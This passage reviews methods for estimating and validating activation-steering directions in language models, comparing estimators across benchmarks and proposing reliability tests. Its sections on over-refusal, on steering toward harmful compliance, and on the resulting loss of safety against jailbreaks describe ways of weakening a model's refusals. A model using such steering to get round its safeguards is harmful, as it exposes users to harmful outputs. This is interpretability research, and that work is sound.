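Of the methods called "PCA", the successful one least resembles a principal component. Its matrix describes only how positive examples differ from one another, not how they differ from negative ones. Steering adds a single vector, so the method must combine its components into one. Xenos and colleagues presumably do this by projecting the mean shift onto them, as in their own method. If so, the result is a filtered mean difference, and its success is evidence for the mean difference.

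The tuning results fit this reading. For personality traits and emotions, Xenos and colleagues selected the number of components for each of 36 combinations of model and target. They selected a single component for only one combination, and they selected 32 components most often.

The filter may help by removing sampling error. Projecting onto 32 directions discards the error in thousands of others, along with any part of δ that lies there. Removing sampling error could also explain some of the advantage of contrastive covariance steering, since "PCA" improves on the mean difference without penalizing nuisance variation.

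On average, the single-component methods perform worse than the mean difference in both studies, but the size of the gap differs greatly. In the second study, the component keeps the mean shift, and all the additive methods use the same set of candidate strengths, measured relative to activation size. The gap there is small, at 229 compared with 236 percent for emotions, so much of PCA's poor performance in the first study probably comes from centering or vector length.

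### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

The text concepts in the second study come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built to test detection and steering on the same data. It has 500 concepts, such as references to a particular bridge, with 144 training examples for each. Wu and colleagues used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B and scaled the vectors below to length 1. For each method and concept, they chose the best of 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

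The table averages results over the four layers. F1 is measured on a realistic test in which only about 1 percent of passages contain the concept. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction.

| Estimator | Detection, AUROC | Detection, F1 with rare positives | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.75 | 0.239 |
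| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.69 | 0.098 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.22 | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive activations | 0.652 | 0.11 | 0.105 |

The first two rows are the clearest published example of detection and steering requiring different directions. Logistic regression and the mean difference don't differ significantly in AUROC for detecting concepts, but logistic regression's steering score is less than half the mean difference's. Wu and colleagues tuned the strength of both vectors in the same way, so unequal strengths can't explain the gap in steering scores.

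The last row also bears on the conflict over PCA. The method in that row uses the same kind of data as the successful "PCA" of Xenos and colleagues, but it keeps only the first component and scores less than half as much as the mean difference. The first component of the positive activations is evidently a poor steering vector by itself.

The detection scores are less informative about difficult behaviors. A classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, so most of these concepts have obvious vocabulary. It did worse when positives were rare, with an average F1 of 0.53.

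The training data also contain a confound, because GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones. The mean difference therefore includes differences between the two models' writing, which are similar for every concept. Subtracting a grand mean over all the concepts would cancel most of this shared part. That is probably one reason measuring from the grand mean improved steering for Xenos and colleagues even without their projection. This change alone accounted for about half of their method's gain over the ordinary mean difference.

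Simple vectors perform poorly overall on this benchmark. Prompting scored 0.894, while a method that trains one direction for both detection and steering, using the likelihood of the desired text, scored 0.543. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is still far behind prompting, at least for making a model mention a concept.

### An earlier comparison on grammar

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), an older benchmark, ranks logistic regression above the mean difference for intervention. It tests nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on 29 grammatical tasks. In a typical task, the model reads "The author near the senators" and should continue with "is", while "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". The researchers replaced the component of the first prompt's activation along a direction with the same component from the second prompt's activation,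 then measured how far the prediction moved from "is" to "are" in log odds.

On the largest model, the average effect was 3.42 for logistic regression, 2.91 for the mean difference, 1.81 for PCA on all activations, 0.27 for LDA and 0.01 for a random direction. Logistic regression had a larger average effect than the mean difference at every model size. However, for all but the three smallest models, Arora and colleagues reported the better of two logistic regressions with different settings, while the mean difference has no settings to tune. The pairs come from templates and differ in only one word, so they contain much less nuisance variation than most behavior data.

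LDA did badly on both the largest and smallest models. The largest has 4,096 dimensions, and the researchers used 400 training examples, too few to invert the covariance matrix without regularization. This could explain the poor result on that model, but the smallest model has only 128 dimensions, and LDA's effect there was 0.11, compared with 1.04 for the mean difference.

The form of the intervention helps explain this. Swapping components moves an activation only as far as the two inputs differ along the chosen direction. LDA favors directions with little variance, where the classes may be well separated in standard deviations but close together in absolute terms. In the earlier two-coordinate example, with δ = (3, 1), a swap along the mean difference moves the average activation by 3.16, compared with 1.09 along the LDA direction. Arora and colleagues didn't tune the intervention strength,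 which could have offset LDA's smaller shift.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Steering can change behaviors that the investigator didn't intend to change. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) measured this on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with 17 datasets. They steered harmfulness, hallucination and bias, and defined entanglement as the root-mean-square change on the datasets for all other behaviors. The ratio of the change in the intended behavior to the entanglement is higher when steering is more selective.

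Three of the study's five methods use the mean difference, but they differ in prompt format and in how they apply the vector. When the researchers steered Qwen toward answering harmful requests, these three had ratios of 9.40, 4.48 and 0.16. PCA had a ratio of 0.19, and the method from *Representation Engineering* had 0.30. Since the mean difference produced both the highest and the lowest ratio, the differences between methods are poor evidence about the estimators.

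The best method also changed with the behavior. For hallucination on Llama, PCA had the highest ratio, 1.71, compared with 0.77 for the best mean-difference method. For bias, the method from *Representation Engineering* was best on Gemma and Qwen, with ratios of 7.05 and 8.70. But a high ratio can come from tiny side effects, and Siu and colleagues note that this method had little absolute effect on bias.

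Regardless of method, steering toward harmful compliance consistently made the models more sycophantic, while performance on reasoning questions changed little. Other side effects depended on the model. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

### Reducing over-refusal

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tried to reduce over-refusal while preserving refusals of harmful requests. An example of over-refusal is declining to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used 256 training examples and four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They tuned every method with the same search, which rewarded compliance with harmless requests and penalized compliance with harmful ones.

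The table shows the average change across the four models, in percentage points, for three of the five methods. The third method computes one mean difference for over-refusal and another for refusal of harmful requests, then makes the first perpendicular to the second.

| Method | Harmless requests answered, familiar dataset | Harmless requests answered, new dataset | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
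|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | +17.0 | +24.8 | −2.5 | −18.8 |
| Logistic regression | +15.0 | +27.5 | −4.3 | −16.0 |
| Perpendicular mean difference | +13.3 | +35.0 | +1.8 | −14.0 |

The mean difference and logistic regression did about equally well, and which one did better varied by model. The perpendicular version had the best results in three of the four columns. Much of its 35-point gain came from one model, where it raised compliance by 57 points. It also changes the activations differently from the other two, so its advantage may not come from the direction alone.

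Safety on jailbreaks fell on all four models, and the loss was larger than the differences between methods. Safety on ordinary harmful requests barely changed. Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix have activations close to those of harmless requests. Adding one vector to every activation moves all prompts by the same amount, so prompts near the boundary between refusing and complying cross it first. If jailbreaks and over-refused requests both lie near that boundary, a better estimate of the direction won't separate them.

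### Deception, sycophancy and evaluation awareness

Controlled comparisons of estimators are harder to find for these three behaviors. The closest evidence on deception comes from Marks and Tegmark, who steered models' true-or-false judgments. The mean difference worked better than logistic regression, but its advantage nearly disappeared on the larger model.

The truthfulness benchmark used by Xenos and colleagues seems relevant, but its score multiplies the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a vector can raise the score by making the model more willing to answer without making it more honest. For example, when asked who collects baby teeth from under pillows, the unsteered Qwen model replied that it had no comment, which counts as true but uninformative. With contrastive covariance steering, it explained that the tooth fairy is a myth.

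In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments on detecting deception, the choice of training instructions had a large effect, so a comparison of estimators that uses one pair of instructions could easily reverse with another.

The same problem arises with evaluation awareness, because the mean difference depended heavily on the wording in Noël's experiments. A higher AUROC for one estimator would also mean little unless it exceeded the AUROC of Noël's content-free directions.

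Siu and colleagues measure sycophancy only as a side effect of steering other behaviors, and it isn't one of the seven behaviors Im and Li study. The mean difference is a reasonable first choice for sycophancy, but this is an extrapolation from its strong results on corrigibility and refusal.

### Comparing the studies

Only two of these studies, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Goyal and Daumé, tuned the estimators nearly equally. Each searched the same range of strengths for every steering vector and used separate data for choosing and testing. Im and Li used the same multipliers on vectors of very different lengths. Xenos and colleagues used comparable strengths but gave some methods extra parameters, and Arora and colleagues tuned only logistic regression. Siu and colleagues searched the same range of layers for every method but varied the prompts and the intervention along with the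 estimator.

Of the six studies, only Im and Li's is limited to a single model. The table leaves out methods trained directly on the model's output and adds two results from earlier sections.

| Behavior | Use | Best estimator | Margin | Held fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (Im and Li) | Steering | Mean difference | 90% accuracy; classifier 82%, PCA 68% | Data, layer, multipliers; not vector length | 1 |
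| Refusal, multiple choice (Im and Li) | Steering | Mean difference | 90% accuracy; classifier 80%, PCA 64% | Data, layer, multipliers; not vector length | 1 |
| Text concepts (Wu and colleagues) | Detection | Mean difference and logistic regression | AUROC 0.942 and 0.940; best PCA 0.712 | Data, layers | 2 |
| Text concepts (Wu and colleagues) | Steering | Mean difference | 0.239; best PCA 0.127, logistic regression 0.098 | Data, layers, vector length, strengths | 2 |
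| Emotions (Xenos and colleagues) | Steering | Mean shift filtered by contrastive covariance | +321%; unfiltered mean difference +236% | Data, layer, strengths; not number of tuned parameters | 3 |
| Over-refusal (Goyal and Daumé) | Steering | No consistent winner | Mean difference +17.0 points, logistic regression +15.0 | Data, tuning procedure | 4 |
| Grammar (Arora and colleagues) | Swapping components | Logistic regression | 3.42; mean difference 2.91, LDA 0.27 | Data, layers, intervention | 9, one family |
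| Truth of statements (Marks and Tegmark) | Steering | Mean difference | 0.77 to 0.13 at 13B; 0.58 to 0.55 at 70B | Training statements | 2, one family |
| Harmful prompts (*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*) | Detection | LDA | 0.5 to 0.8 F1 points over the mean difference | Data, features, final classifier | 3 |

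## Testing an estimated direction

Published comparisons can help you choose which estimator to try first, but they can't establish whether a particular vector estimated from a particular dataset is any good. Resampling and label-shuffling tests of the vector take little compute because they mostly need only stored activations. Steering and removal tests take more because they require running the model again. A direction that passes one of these tests can still fail another.

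### Split-half agreement

One way to test an estimated direction is to divide the pairs into two halves, compute a direction from each and take the cosine between them. Pairs that share a topic should go into the same half, because otherwise the topic influences both directions and inflates the cosine.

To see what the cosine means, write the two estimates as δ + e₁ and δ + e₂, with independent errors. In thousands of dimensions the errors are usually almost perpendicular to δ and to each other. The inner product of the two estimates is then close to ‖δ‖², and the squared length of each is close to ‖δ‖² plus its expected squared error. The split-half agreement r is therefore

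r ≈ ‖δ‖² / (‖δ‖² + error)

The right-hand side is also the square of each half's cosine with δ. An agreement of 0.5 thus means that each half has a cosine of about 0.71 with the target. The full dataset has half the squared error, so its cosine with the target, C, satisfies

C² ≈ 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a whole test from its two halves.

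In the running example, each half has 100 pairs and an expected squared error of 40.96, so r = 25/65.96 = 0.38. Each half has a cosine of 0.62 with δ. The formula gives a cosine of 0.74 for all 200 pairs, which matches the direct calculation.

Split-half agreement detects sampling error but misses errors that both halves share. Suppose every positive example in the running example has a formatting quirk that shifts activations by 10, perpendicular to the behavior direction. Agreement then rises from 0.38 to 0.75, while the cosine between the full-data estimate and the behavior direction falls from 0.74 to 0.41.

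### Accurate classifiers with unstable directions

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, from September 2026, tests sentiment directions this way. Each pair has a pleased message and an annoyed message about the same topic. For each language, the researchers used ten topics to choose a layer and fifteen others to measure agreement, averaging over 100 splits. The table shows the range over four models at the last token, for text by native writers. The third column contains the values from the second after applying the Spearman–Brown formula. The accuracy is for logistic regression at the same layer.

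| Language | Agreement of mean differences | Implied cosine with the target | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74 to 0.87 | 0.92 to 0.96 | 96.7% to 100% |
| Hausa | 0.59 to 0.76 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 76.7% to 86.7% |
| Yoruba | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.43 to 0.76 | 62.5% to 74.2% |

The classifiers beat chance even in Yoruba, where the directions barely reproduce. The gap between accuracy and reproducibility is even clearer in English activations averaged over all tokens. In the smallest Gemma model, logistic regression reached 94.2 percent accuracy on these activations, but its weights from two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of only 0.18.

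This is possible because a direction can classify well even when it is far from accurate. In the running example, a direction whose cosine with δ is 0.33 would put 95 percent of new pairs in the right order.

The mean difference agreed better across halves than the logistic regression weights did in all 23 comparisons. The researchers had chosen the layers where the mean difference agreed best, which somewhat favors that estimator.

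The study also contains a real example of a shared confound. In one model, with activations averaged over the tokens of Yoruba text, the layer with the best agreement scored 0.943. But the sentiment direction at that layer had a cosine of 0.997 with a direction separating long messages from short ones. The researchers therefore excluded layers where this cosine was 0.15 or higher.

### Bootstrap over pairs

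A bootstrap sample draws n pairs from the original n with replacement, so some pairs appear more than once and others not at all. Recomputing a direction, a score or an angle on a few hundred such samples shows how much it varies with the choice of pairs. As with split halves, the resampling should draw whole topics rather than individual pairs.

Researchers often compare each bootstrap direction with the full-data direction, but the two share data. For the mean difference, resampling adds about as much new error as δ̂ already contains. If b is the typical cosine between a bootstrap direction and δ̂, then

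C² ≈ 2 − 1/b²

A bootstrap cosine of 0.71 corresponds to pure noise. A bootstrap cosine of 0.80 implies a cosine of only 0.66 with the target, 0.90 implies 0.87, and 0.95 implies 0.94.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used this comparison for six categories of moral content, such as care and fairness, in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*. For each category, he trained a linear classifier on 32 pairs in 2,048 dimensions, then retrained it on each of 200 bootstrap samples. He counted a direction as stable if the retrained directions had an average cosine above 0.8 with the full-data direction. Almost all directions from layer 6 onward were stable by this measure, while most from earlier layers had averages between 0.74 and 0.80.

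That threshold is too low. A bootstrap sample contains about 63 percent of the distinct pairs. If the data were noise spread equally over all dimensions, a classifier trained to the widest margin would have a bootstrap cosine of about √0.63 = 0.80. With less training, it would behave more like the mean difference, which has a bootstrap cosine of 0.71 on noise. The moral directions can't be pure noise, since they classified held-out sentences almost perfectly, but they could still be far from their targets.

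Reblitz-Richardson's two main conclusions are that the six directions share a component and that they are clearly separate. Sampling error weakens the second conclusion more than the first. The six directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts he tested in the same way, and independent sampling errors can't produce a shared component. However, those errors would make the directions look more separate than they are. If each direction had a cosine of 0.66 with its target, the true average cosine between categories would be about 0.6.

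He also estimated directions from a published set of moral vignettes, with five per category. The two datasets' directions for the same category had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Five vignettes are too few to tell whether wording or sampling error caused the disagreement.

### Shuffled labels

A permutation test shows what the procedure returns when there is no behavior to find. It swaps the two members of each pair at random and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If several pairs share a topic, the test either swaps them all or leaves them all as they are. If k of B shuffled datasets score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1).

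The squared length of the mean difference, ‖δ̂‖², is a simple statistic to compare between real and shuffled labels. In the running example, it is about 45.5 with the real labels and 20.6 with shuffled ones, and the shuffled values vary by less than 1. Shuffling also shows how much of a high detection score comes from searching over many layers. It doesn't expose confounds, because it breaks the labels' link to a confound as well as to the behavior. Content-free directions like Noël's are more useful for detecting confounds, provided the test set is also free of the confound.

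Shuffled directions are less useful as a control for steering, because they can stay close to the real one. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show that after rescaling, the cosine between a shuffled direction and δ̂ has a standard deviation of about

A = (root mean square of D along δ̂) / (root mean square length of D)

Adding pairs doesn't reduce A, because it shrinks the shuffled vector's total length and its component along δ̂ at the same rate. A is about 0.11 in the running example, but it was 0.61 for a sycophancy dataset in Qwen3 14B, where a quarter of the shuffled directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. The control is therefore hardest to outperform when the paired differences agree most. Researchers who use this control should report A with their results.

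### Random directions

A steering effect is weak evidence for an estimated direction unless it is larger than the effect of steering with a random direction. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3 14B away from sycophancy with a mean difference vector and with several kinds of random directions, using 320 of each kind. They adjusted the steering strengths so that every vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. This is fairer than matching the vectors' lengths, because vectors of equal length can disrupt a model by very different amounts.

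The mean difference moved the sycophancy score by 4.23. Random directions drawn equally from all dimensions moved it by 1.12 on average, and 95 percent of them moved it by less than 2.35. Random directions within the first eight principal components of the activations were a much stricter control, and 95 percent of them moved the score by less than 3.84. No random direction of either kind moved the score more than the mean difference did.

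The random directions should therefore have the same covariance as ordinary activations, as in the test for adding components. This control shows whether random directions of this kind produce the same effect as the estimated one. It doesn't detect a confound in the labels. For example, if the labels correlate with answer letters, the estimated direction could represent the letters instead of the behavior and still outperform every random direction.

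### Held-out topics and framings

The test data should differ from the training data in everything that shouldn't matter. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) give an example of what an ordinary test split misses. They built directions from multiple-choice questions in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". On new questions with the same lettering, steering shifted the answer scores toward the intended meaning by an average of 4.63.

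They then changed which letter stood for which meaning, without changing the vectors. When A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the shift toward the intended meaning was −0.33 and the shift toward the original letter was 3.00, so the vectors mostly encoded the letters rather than their meanings.

Datasets that balance the letters should be less affected. The result also varied by task. Letters mattered more than meanings on a second dataset when Gao and colleagues averaged over models, but meanings mattered more on a third.

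Another check is to estimate the direction again from independently produced text. For one Gemma model, sentiment directions from native Hausa text and from machine-translated English had a cosine of 0.58. Sampling error alone would have lowered the cosine only to about 0.82, so the two datasets would give somewhat different directions even without sampling error. Held-out data can't expose a confound that its new topics and wordings share with the old ones.

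### Causal tests

Steering tests whether a direction can change the behavior, and removal tests whether the behavior depends on that direction. In both cases the investigator should fix the vector and its strength before looking at the test prompts, compare the result with those from random directions, and check that the text stays fluent. Steering with the opposite vector should have the opposite effect.

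The test also needs prompts on which the behavior should not change. Luo and colleagues reused their vectors on 64 science facts, each with one prompt from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested two models with two ways of scoring answers. In all four combinations, steering made the model favor the correct answer more when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model favor the correct answer less when the user was right, so the vectors seem to have encouraged contradicting the user more than honesty.

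The results also depended on the answer format. Qwen was the only model to pass either of the scored tests, but when people rated freely written answers, steering it raised the share of mistaken users it corrected by less than 2 percentage points. Steering DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised that share by 17 points without harming its answers to users who were right.

### Why a successful test doesn't single out one direction

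Many directions other than δ̂ would pass the same steering test. Luo and colleagues pooled the mean difference with their 960 random and shuffled directions, then grouped the directions by their cosine with the mean difference.

| Cosine with the mean difference | Share of its steering effect |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

A direction 73 degrees from the mean difference thus had almost three quarters of the mean difference's effect. These figures come from one behavior at one layer of one model, and the groups mix different kinds of direction.

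Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector cannot be uniquely determined from its effect on a model's output. They assume that the network is smooth, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. A small steering step αv then changes the model's scores for the next token by approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves this approximate change the same.

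The algebra is correct, but such a v₀ may not exist. J has one row for every token in the vocabulary, far more rows than columns, so it need not send any nonzero vector to zero. J also changes with the prompt, and the same v₀ would have to work for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of inert directions from how little the activations vary along them. But Guo and colleagues' construction shows that a direction can have a large effect even if recorded activations never vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between low variation and inertness.

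Venkatesh and Kurapath's own measurements suggest that perpendicular directions also affect the model's output. On Qwen2.5 3B, adding a perpendicular vector as long as v changed the next-token scores 85 to 105 percent as much as steering with v did. They emphasize that replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more. But replacing v both removes the old vector and adds a new one, so it should have a larger effect even if every direction affects the output.

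A weaker version of their conclusion is more defensible. A test of one trait measures one number, and to first order that number depends only on the component of v along the number's gradient. In a 4,096-dimensional space, v can therefore change in 4,095 dimensions without affecting the score on a given prompt. In their experiments, adding random perpendicular vectors usually made little difference to ratings of traits such as formality. Small differences could also mean that steering itself had little effect, so Luo and colleagues' results are better evidence.

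The activations still determine δ unambiguously. Ambiguity arises when someone infers from a steering effect that δ is the direction the model uses. A workshop version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, lists statistical independence and sparsity among the assumptions that bear on this problem, but the later version does not test them.

Removing the direction can be a stricter test. *LEACE* proves that if a newly trained linear classifier can do no better than a constant prediction after one direction is projected out, that direction must be δ. Passing this test confirms only that the direction matches the data's mean difference, which may still include a confound.

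### Using geometry to shorten the search

Steering tests are expensive partly because the best layer varies. A cheap guide is the class separation along the estimated direction, which Braun used to predict which datasets would steer well:

d′ = (difference between the class means along δ̂) / (within-class standard deviation along δ̂)

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used d′ to choose which layers to steer for five behaviors in three models. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 runs. On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took five runs and achieved a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and achieved 97 percent.

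For free-form answers, the top three layers achieved 100 percent with activations averaged over the response and 90 percent with its last token. Using only the top layer with the last token achieved just 33 percent. In one case, hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B, the top three layers by d′ raised multiple-choice accuracy from 36 to 66 percent, while the best layer raised it to 80 percent.

Hundia and colleagues also tried to judge individual answers by which side of the midpoint their activations fell on. This worked well for three behaviors on multiple-choice questions, but poorly for sycophancy and survival instinct and inconsistently for free-form answers.

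Investigators should compute d′ on pairs that they didn't use to estimate the direction. With 200 examples per class and equal noise in 4,096 dimensions, a direction fitted to pure noise would have a d′ of about 6.4 on its own training data. This inflation matters less for ranking layers than for judging a single value, as long as it is similar at every layer.

Bhattarai and Alhanai found that intrinsic dimension, a more elaborate geometric measure of the paired differences, predicted steerability much less well than the ratio of squared mean difference to variance. The size of the difference alone may not be enough to predict steerability. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviors between the size of the activation difference and how strongly steered answers expressed the trait. That analysis apparently didn't divide by the variance, and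 it measured the final level of the trait instead of the improvement, which may explain why the results conflict.

### A worked report

Suppose an investigator estimates a sycophancy direction by averaging the activation differences across 288 pairs. The pairs cover 24 topics and 36 combinations of wordings. The results below are invented. "Random directions" are sampled with the covariance of ordinary activations and matched to the sycophancy direction's effect on unrelated prompts.

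| Number to publish | Result | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Split-half agreement, split by topic | 0.74, implying a cosine of 0.92 with δ | Below 0.68: collect more pairs |
| Highest agreement in 99 shuffled datasets | 0.09 | Real value no higher: double the data once, then drop the claim |
| Cosine with a length direction | 0.06 | 0.15 or more: rebalance the data |
| Cosine between directions from separate wordings, corrected for sampling error | 0.71 | Below 0.5: add wordings or narrow the claim |
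| AUROC on new topics and wordings | 0.84; word counts 0.62, best shuffled direction 0.66 | No better than both baselines: drop the detection claim |
| Change in agreement with mistaken users when subtracting the vector | −24 points; strongest of 99 random directions −9 | No stronger than random: change estimator |
| Same, when adding the vector | +19 points | No reversal: drop the steering claim |
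| Change in agreement with correct users when subtracting the vector | −2 points | A fall of more than 5 points: describe the effect as contradiction |

The report should also give the layer, the number of layers searched, the range of agreement across splits and the change in fluency. The 0.68 threshold corresponds to a cosine of 0.90 with δ. The other thresholds are judgment calls, so the investigator should set them before seeing the results.

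You can also use the split-half agreement to calculate how much data to add. An agreement of 0.50 implies a cosine of 0.82 for the full dataset, and raising that cosine to 0.90 would take about 2.1 times as many pairs. If agreement is already high but the direction fails on new wordings, more pairs won't help because the problem is in the design of the data.

If the direction detects the behavior on new data but doesn't steer the model, the estimator is a more likely cause of the failure. An investigator using LDA or logistic regression should try a stronger penalty or the mean difference. If the mean difference also fails to steer the model at the three layers with the highest d′, the investigator should claim only that the direction detects the behavior.

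The results in the table would support the claims that the direction detects sycophancy on new topics and that subtracting it reduces sycophancy in this model, but they would not support a claim that the model represents sycophancy only along this direction.
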